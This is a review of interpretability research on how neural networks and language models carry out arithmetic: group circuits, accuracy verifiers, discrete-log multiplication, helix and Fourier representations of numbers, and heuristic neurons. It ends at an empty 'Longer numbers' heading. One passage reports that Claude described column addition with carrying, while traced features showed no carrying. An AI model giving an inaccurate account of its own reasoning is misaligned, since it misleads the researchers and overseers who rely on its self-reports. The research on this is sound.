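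The formula shows that the matrix account was close, because the penalty tends to grow with the number of misplaced cards, which the trace measures. But with the values in the table, a wrong answer that exchanges the cards in intermediate places 1 and 2 has a sum of 2, while one that exchanges those in places 1 and 5 has a sum of 8. Both get three cards right, so they have the same trace. This may partly explain why the traces left 15 per cent of the variation in Chughtai and colleagues' logits unexplained.

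It also explains a puzzling result in their paper. Networks learned S5's other representation with 4 × 4 matrices, the standard one multiplied by the sign, much less often than the standard one. The smallest set of vectors for this other representation has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they wrote programs called verifiers. A verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be weak.

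The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's logit leads all others in that network, then finds an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also answer correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass this check.

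Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy without needing any explanation of how it works. A good explanation should make the calculation shorter. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, changing the inputs only rearranges the neurons' contributions, so the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair, and a single run of the idealised network is enough to find that margin.

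| Method, on 100 S5 networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The guarantees were near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for the others, giving an average of 50.4 per cent. Many of the failures occurred because the neurons did not share one fixed direction or because some of the pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. Networks without a shared direction also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that they had learned a poorer solution. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half the networks they trained.

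The coset account specifies little about the exact sizes of the weights, so its score of zero reflects worst-case assumptions the verifier had to make about them. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that no strict procedure exists for turning an informal explanation into a verifier. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it.

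They think interventions have the opposite weakness. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, they got results in the same direction. The improvement with the absolute value may therefore not be specific to coset circuits.

### Multiplication as addition in disguise

Researchers initially found no compact algorithm in networks trained on modular multiplication. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The networks trained on multiplication used every frequency about equally, while those trained on addition used only a few, as in earlier work.

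Furuta and colleagues took a transformer that had learned addition, froze everything except the vectors for its input and output tokens, and trained those on multiplication. With little training data, it learned faster than a new network, and the same was true when going from multiplication to addition. Reusing the input vectors and retraining the rest hindered learning. They suggested that the two tasks need different representations of the numbers but might share an algorithm. The test was not very reliable, however, since freezing a transformer that had learned subtraction helped little even when the new vectors were trained on subtraction again.

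*The Discrete-Log Clock* explains the missing pattern by the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. If the modulus is prime, the powers of a suitable base run through every number except 0. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power that produces it. With modulus 7 and base 3:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

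Multiplying numbers modulo 7 adds their logarithms. In base 3, the logarithms of 2 and 4 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, and 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7. The product 2 × 4 = 8 also leaves a remainder of 1. The logarithms wrap around at 6. For 5 × 6, the logarithms are 5 and 3, which add up to 8. This is equivalent to 2, the logarithm of 2, and 5 × 6 = 30 also leaves a remainder of 2.

A network could therefore multiply by placing the logarithms on circles and adding them. But a wave in the logarithm looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. For example, a neuron that is positive for even logarithms and negative for odd ones follows the simplest wave, but its signs for the numbers 1 to 6 are +, +, −, +, −, −. An ordinary Fourier transform needs several frequencies to describe that sequence.

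The paper tests this on a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, again with base 3. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embeddings, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of its signal at a single frequency. With the numbers sorted by logarithm, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons exceeded 85 per cent. Similar patterns appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80 per cent of the networks trained modulo 113 from different starting points.

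Changing the labels revealed structure that the first analysis had missed, as it did with the colours of Othello discs. The evidence for this relabelling is strong, because a random reordering would be very unlikely to make nearly all the neurons periodic. The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker, because the paper reports no ablations and no test of whether the network adds the logarithms by the Clock or the Pizza method.

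### Numbers without an inverse

Logarithms can't cover every number if the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. The numbers therefore don't form a group under multiplication, and Chughtai and colleagues' scoring rule fails because it needs an inverse for every candidate answer.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem mainly in a transformer trained modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. When no square larger than 1 divides the modulus, as with 165, each class is a group with its own identity element, which acts as 1 within that class. Modulo 15, for example, the class for 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. Its identity is 6, so 6 × 12 = 72 leaves a remainder of 12. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 3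 × 12 = 36 leaves a remainder of 6. They proposed that the network first determines which class the product belongs to, then uses inverses from that class to score the candidate answers.

The embeddings fit this description. When the researchers arranged each class by its own multiplication, a few frequencies accounted for at least 94 per cent of the signal in the five larger classes. For the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, 8 of 79 frequencies accounted for 97 per cent. One attention head's weights changed in blocks that followed the classes, while the other three heads had finer patterns within them.

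The theory's predicted scores explained between 71.2 and 99.4 per cent of the variation in the logits, depending on the class. The fit was best for a class of only two numbers, 55 and 110, where few predictions could be wrong. It was worst for the numbers with ordinary inverses, which the original matrix account should already cover.

Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational" and leave interventions and the details of how the MLP combines the two numbers to later work. Their logit test also resembles the one that Chughtai and colleagues' account passed on permutations, where a good fit to the traces did not reveal how the neurons computed them. Their theory does not yet cover moduli divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 12. Modulo 12, 6 × 6 leaves a remainder of 0, so the class that contains 6 is not a group.

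## How do language models represent numbers when they add?

Sums wrap around in modular addition, so representing numbers as points on a circle suits small transformers trained only on that task. Language models learn ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around, as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers had more reason to guess that these models place numbers along a line in order of size, or store the decimal digits separately, as people do on paper.

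### A number line or separate digits

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for a linear representation of numbers with 2 to 10 digits in LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B. Their linear probes' estimates correlated highly with the true values at every layer, and non-linear probes did no better. But fewer than half the estimates came within 1 per cent of the right number, which is too imprecise for exact sums. When the researchers pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction, the answer increased in up to 73 per cent of cases, though this was a lenient test because an increase of any size counted as a success.

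*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes models make when they add. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers had only one incorrect digit. If the model represented numbers as noisy positions on a number line, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the right one.

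Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle of ten points. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input does not divide these numbers into digits.

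To find out whether Llama uses the digits, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, though about half its answers came close. A similar edit along a number line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but Llama may also store the number in another form or pass some of the information on before layer 3.

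### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a periodic pattern that neither guess had fully predicted. They fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7 per cent of new problems correctly. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the possible answers.

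For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of numbers that share a remainder with 108, such as all even numbers. A Fourier transform of the logits showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the MLPs also produced waves with much longer periods. A long wave can peak near 108 but barely separates it from 107 and 109. Adding a wave with period 2 separates 108 from both neighbours, although that wave alone has the same value at 8 and 108.

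Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour by filtering out the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones:

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% correct | 99.1% correct | 5.9% correct |
| Short | 98.1% correct | 78.4% correct | 27.1% correct |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without attention's short waves, its errors were smaller than 6. So the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders, although the MLPs also contribute short waves.

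The model needed to be pretrained on text first. When GPT-2-XL was trained on addition from scratch, it had no such short waves. Its accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small trained from scratch reached only 54 per cent accuracy, but it reached 100 per cent when the researchers gave it number vectors from a pretrained model and kept them fixed during training.

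### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the waves in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly, respectively.

In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, the strongest direction of variation for these numbers was roughly a straight line. A Fourier transform also showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a corkscrew, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a generalised helix with one line and four circles:

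h_a = C · B(a),

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)).

Here h_a is the residual stream at the token for a, and C is a matrix, fitted separately for each layer, that turns the nine numbers in B(a) into a vector of the model's full size. For 37,

B(37) = (37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73).

| Part of the helix | Position of 37 | Other numbers from 0 to 99 in the same position |
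|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | None |
| Circle with period 2 | 180° | All other odd numbers |
| Circle with period 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| Circle with period 10 | 252° | 7, 17, 27, 47, … |
| Circle with period 100 | 133.2° | None |

The circle with period 10 matches Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit. Their circle for the tens digit would put all numbers from 30 to 39 at one point, but the helix spreads them over 32° of the circle with period 100. The numbers 37 and 137 fall at the same point on each of the four circles, so only the line can separate them when a sum exceeds 99.

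Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers 0 to 359 but disappeared when they included 360. They chose period 100 because its wave was large and because people write numbers in base 10. The formula may not extend to larger numbers, since GPT-J's line has a sharp break at 100.

### Does the helix preserve what the model uses?

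To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a problem a′ + b and replaced the residual stream at the first number with the fitted vector for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. If the fit had discarded information needed for the addition, the increase should have been much smaller than the one from patching in the original vector.

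The researchers compared the helix with three other ways of compressing the vector: the circles alone, a polynomial with nine terms, and the first nine principal components. The table shows the scores at the best layer in GPT-J for addition and five other tasks. Integer division drops the remainder, so 37 divided by 5 gives 7.

| Task | Original vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
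|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Integer division by 5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the original vector's effect. Most of this came from the circles, since removing the line reduced the effect only slightly. The polynomial, a smooth curve without circles, did much worse. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just anything. The helix also did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. Deleting its directions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

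The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On integer division it only matched the polynomial, which suggests that the circles matter little for that task. Even the equation, whose answer is just a, seems to need something the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition but may use additional representations of numbers for other tasks.

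### From two helices to a third

If a model stores numbers on circles, it could add them by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 37 + 25, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the circle with period 100, the angles 133.2° and 90° add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. On the line, 37 and 25 add up to 62 directly.

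Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models use the Clock. They traced the steps in GPT-J, whose neurons are easier to analyse because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's. GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

1. The tokens for a and b hold a helix each.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
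4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits.

For the second step, the researchers found that patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. They classified 11 of the 20 as heads that move a and b, and 5 as heads that pass the helix of the sum to the logits. The other 4 had a mixed role and may help build the sum.

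To separate the third step from the fourth, the researchers measured how much of each MLP's effect on the answer was direct and how much passed through later layers. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 acted mostly through later layers, and the helix of a + b described their outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, more of the effect was direct. At the equals sign, the nine-term helix of a + b preserved more of the answer at some layers than 27 principal components did.

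The researchers also examined about 1 per cent of the neurons. GPT-J could still solve 80 per cent of the problems when they fixed all the other neurons at their average values. The inputs to the examined neurons followed waves in a, b and a + b, with the same periods as the helix. The waves in a and b dominated in layers 14 to 18, and the waves in a + b dominated in later layers. When the researchers replaced the inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

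### How far the evidence supports the Clock

These experiments support the claim that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix between layers 14 and 27, but they provide less evidence about how it computes it. A model that added digit by digit or looked up the answer would also end with a helix for a + b if it stored numbers as helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, but acknowledge that they could not isolate this calculation.

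The evidence from neurons doesn't settle the question either. Neurons in small transformers trained on modular addition also receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, and researchers have described the algorithm in those models as a Pizza. Each of Kantamneni and Tegmark's patches also took all its positions from a single number. A sharper test would combine one number's position on the period-10 circle with the rest of another number's helix. If GPT-J adds the angles on each circle, the last digit of its answer should depend on the first number and the approximate size on the second.

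GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent. Numbers that differ by 10 share their positions on three of the four circles. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that the model wasn't just failing to carry. The researchers think the errors arise when the model converts the helix into logits, which typically rise and fall with a period of 10.

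Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would not just use the line. After reducing GPT-J's number vectors to 50 dimensions, they fitted a line that explained 99.7 per cent of the remaining variation. Adding two points on this line gave the right sum less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right. A circle with few positions tolerates more noise, because a small error in the angle seldom changes the digit.

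### Later tests

Zhou, Fu, their two co-authors and Mikhail Belkin later showed in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that Fourier peaks alone are poor evidence of how a model represents numbers. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe recovered the last digit from its number vectors no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

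A peak reflects only averages. The vectors for numbers ending in 7 may differ on average from those for numbers ending in 8, but if the vectors within each group vary widely, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark used such peaks to choose their periods, but their main evidence comes from patching, which this criticism does not affect.

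Fu and colleagues also qualified the earlier finding about models trained from scratch. Models trained only on nine-digit addition, with three digits per token, did develop usable periodic features. In this setup, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task is periodic. With three-digit sums that fit into one token, the features depended on the training method and the random starting point.

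Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, re-examined Kantamneni and Tegmark's three models at the equals sign, on two-digit addition and multiplication. When the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number, which they regard as a refinement of the original helix. They also tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity they were probing or came from a related one. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the product of the two last digits.

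To find out, they removed the related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81 per cent of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing method, the evidence for the shape did not increase, so they classed it as inherited. This rule is strict, since a quantity fully determined by another will normally fail it. Only 46 combinations passed all their tests, including whether the output depends on the shape. But inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others. The result is therefore a reason not to read too much into a good fit at the equals sign, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the helix.

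The activations for longer sums have a different geometry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. In the final layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Each cluster was divided according to the carry from the columns to the right, which could be 0, 1 or 2.

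The activations also varied smoothly with what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. If the next column adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. Most errors occurred when the activations lay between clusters. In these cases the model got the carry wrong and wrote a digit that was off by one. When GPT-J's answers were off by 10, the errors showed no link with carrying, but GPT-J produces its whole answer as a single token.

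Some evidence also supports the digit hypothesis. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also cites evidence from Štefánik and colleagues that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. A model could have both features, storing each number as a helix and using different components to work on each digit.

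The Clock claim is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix fits Llama's input numbers well, but the helix of a + b has less effect on its answers than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified or additional algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs multiply two sets of signals. Feucht and colleagues have since found that Llama relies on ordinary base-10 addition even for months and weekdays. Nikankin and colleagues had already attributed arithmetic in such models to many heuristic neurons, which Kantamneni and Tegmark cite as a rival account.

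## Is addition in a language model one procedure or many partial rules?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that neither of the two obvious explanations fits how the company's model Claude gets from "36 + 59 =" to 95 in a single pass. One is that Claude learned the column addition taught at school, which would mean adding 6 and 9, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding it to 3 and 5. The other is that it memorised the sum from its training text, along with thousands of others.

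A model that had learned column addition could add numbers of any size, including in sums it had never seen, whereas one that had memorised a table would fail on any sum missing from the table. The table would also hold 36 + 59 and 46 + 59 as separate facts, so there would be no reason to expect them to share neurons.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the same question in four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number and the answer is a single token, and kept only those the model solved. To find which components matter, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =".

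In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication needed 20. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onwards.

The researchers then replaced the activation of every component outside this circuit with its average. They measured the logit of the right answer as a fraction of the highest logit, and scaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit's score, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. This measure is lenient, because the right answer's logit can be close to the highest without being the highest. Within each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough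 to keep the score high.

Nikankin and colleagues recorded the activity of each of these neurons for pairs of numbers up to 300. Many followed simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. Some neurons fired when a number or the answer lay in a certain range, had certain digits or left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Others fired when the two numbers were equal. In division problems, some promoted a small set of unrelated answers.

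They sorted the neurons automatically. If a rule fits k problems, the program takes the k problems on which the neuron is most active and calculates

score = (number of those problems that fit the rule) / k.

A score of at least 0.6 counts as a match, and a neuron can match several rules. For rules about the answer, the program first multiplies the neuron's activity by the logit its output gives to the right answer, so the neuron must both respond to the problem and promote the right answer. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

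That figure combines strong and weak matches. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that ignored parity would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", but only about 0.1 on a rule about the last digit. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by what people find recognisable.

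### One subtraction, neuron by neuron

The table shows how the rules of seven Llama3-8B neurons apply to 226 − 68 = 158. The first two neurons are in the first layer, where neurons add information about each number separately.

| Layer and neuron | Rule | Does the problem fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 7101 | The number is greater than 100 | Yes, 226 |
| 0, 8969 | The number ends in 8 | Yes, 68 |
| 16, 360 | The second number ends in 8 | Yes |
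| 16, 747 | The answer is below 100 and ends in 5 | No |
| 24, 12439 | The answer is between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| 29, 1647 | The answer is divisible by 8 | No |
| 30, 8806 | The two numbers are equal | No |

Nikankin and colleagues give neuron 12439 as an example for this problem. The other answers in the table follow from the rules, which real neurons do not always match.

Neuron 360 responds to only one of the two numbers being added, so its activation can't determine the answer. The numbers it promotes most, such as 369, 271 and 761, have no obvious connection to the rule, and the researchers think neurons like this pass information to later layers. Neuron 12439 promotes answers directly, but it doesn't distinguish among the 31 numbers in its range. Within that range, a neuron for answers ending in 8 would promote 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for answers with 5 in the tens place would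 promote only 158 of those three. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many numbers, and the model produces the right answer because that number's logit gets the largest total increase.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all neurons that matched a given rule. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule. The researchers attribute this to some neurons not responding to every problem their rule covers, and to other rules also supporting the answer.

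For each problem, the researchers then listed the rules it fits and switched off the neurons that matched those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, and this was true from an early stage of training.

The same account might explain the models' mistakes. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, which is evidence against the explanation that too few rules cover the failed problems. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems, which suggests that the rules exist but sometimes promote the answer too weakly. However, the difference was small and the comparison used only 100 problems.

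Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely. The ablations show that the models need these neurons, but removing them would also ruin the answers if the neurons together carried out a compact procedure. GPT-J's lower accuracy on larger numbers is better evidence against a general procedure. It solved 80.5 per cent of sums of numbers below 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, but only 23 per cent in Nikankin and colleagues' test with numbers up to 300.

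### A rough sum and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs, replacing their neurons with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and the output, then grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram of the computation.

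The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

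Neither path has a step for carrying. In column addition, the carried 1 makes the answer 95 instead of 85. Here the rough estimate rules out 85, and it only has to be within 5 of the true sum to do so.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of endings lookup table features. The last-digit path needs them because a feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. The amount by which the total exceeds the threshold therefore has the form f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), and for every function of this kind

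f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9).

If a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from each digit, its total input for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 equals its total input for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" needs a positive input for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so it must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. The model can avoid this error by first detecting particular pairs of digits, then combining all the pairs whose sums end in 5 in a later layer.

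So the memorisation guess was partly right, but the memorised table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, whereas a table of all sums of numbers below 100 would need 10,000.

The researchers checked the diagram by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit path collapsed, but the size path hardly changed. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths are therefore largely separable, although the diagram does not predict every answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism.

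Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the carrying it described. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass. A researcher who relied on the model's explanation would have wrongly confirmed the guess about column addition.

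### The same rules in other settings

The lookup feature for endings 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one would probably end at minute 45. In academic citations, it helped predict the year of a journal volume. Volume 36 of *Polymer*, for example, was published in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

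The features can also supply an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 raised the logit of 9, but together with features that respond to the form of the expression, they also contributed to the correct answer, 27. Because the features can be reused this way, the lookup table is more like a subroutine than a collection of memorised answers.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models reuse the same neurons when a calculation appears in different formats. They presented the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important neurons separately for each format. The three sets overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they included more. The most important neurons therefore tended to be shared, and they usually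 followed the same types of rule in all three formats.

Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of such failures in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the problem activates a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. But they copied the activations at the last position, in layers where a linear probe can already decode the answer. The copying may have transferred the finished answer, so it is weak evidence of how the neurons calculate it.

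### Do the rules conflict with the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark had proposed that language models store numbers on a helix and add them by adding angles, which sounds very different from a bag of heuristics. But the two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when the sum s ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. With u = s − 5, its output for whole numbers is exactly

(1/10) × [1 + 2cos(2πu/10) + 2cos(4πu/10) + 2cos(6πu/10) + 2cos(8πu/10) + cos(πu)].

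A rule about the last digit is also a set of Fourier features, which are waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found all of these periods except 3⅓ in GPT-2-XL's logits.

The conversion works in the other direction too. The wave cos(2π(s − 5)/10) equals 1 when the sum ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 otherwise. A neuron that receives this wave and fires only above 0.9 follows the last-digit rule. Even a lookup feature can arise in this way. The total

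cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for all other endings. With a threshold of 1.9, a neuron that receives it responds to that pair alone. This is the same form, one wave in a plus one wave in b, that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks trained on modular addition. With a lower threshold, the neuron would respond to many neighbouring pairs, and the network would have to combine several such neurons to find the answer.

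Feucht and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B, on questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Six of the neurons the model uses for addition respond with a period of 5. Their combined output points roughly toward the sum on a circle with period 5, although each neuron alone could be mistaken for a separate rule about remainders. For 18 + 4, the sum's position on the circle is the one shared by 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. Small transformers combine neurons in a similar way to approximate the angle of a modular sum.

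Some rules are harder to fit to the helix. Nikankin and colleagues kept remainder rules for the divisors 7, 11 and 13, which are not among the helix's periods, though they dropped divisors such as 12 and 14 because no neuron matched them. Claude also has features for sums that begin with certain digits, and such numbers don't recur at a fixed interval. Those that begin with 9, for example, include 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the paper on separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, says there is still no unified account of arithmetic in language models.

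The remaining disagreement, like the one about Othello-GPT's heuristics, is whether a short description can generate the rules or each has to be listed separately. If a model adds by angles, its neurons' rules should be related. Neurons with the same period should have phases spread around the circle, and each neuron's phases should determine which answers it promotes. Unrelated rules would not have to follow this pattern. Feucht and colleagues' six neurons suggest that the pattern exists for at least one period, but a full test would cover all the important neurons.

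Removing neurons could also distinguish between the accounts. If a model relies on a table of digit pairs, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, although both equal 95. If several neurons with broad responses compute the answer together, removing one should affect both additions. Nikankin and colleagues grouped neurons by a single property of the numbers or the answer, so their ablations do not test this difference.

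Mistakes are of limited use in deciding between the accounts. GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 fit the helix account, but Claude's two paths would produce the same error whenever the rough estimate was off by more than 5 and the last digit was right.

### Longer numbers

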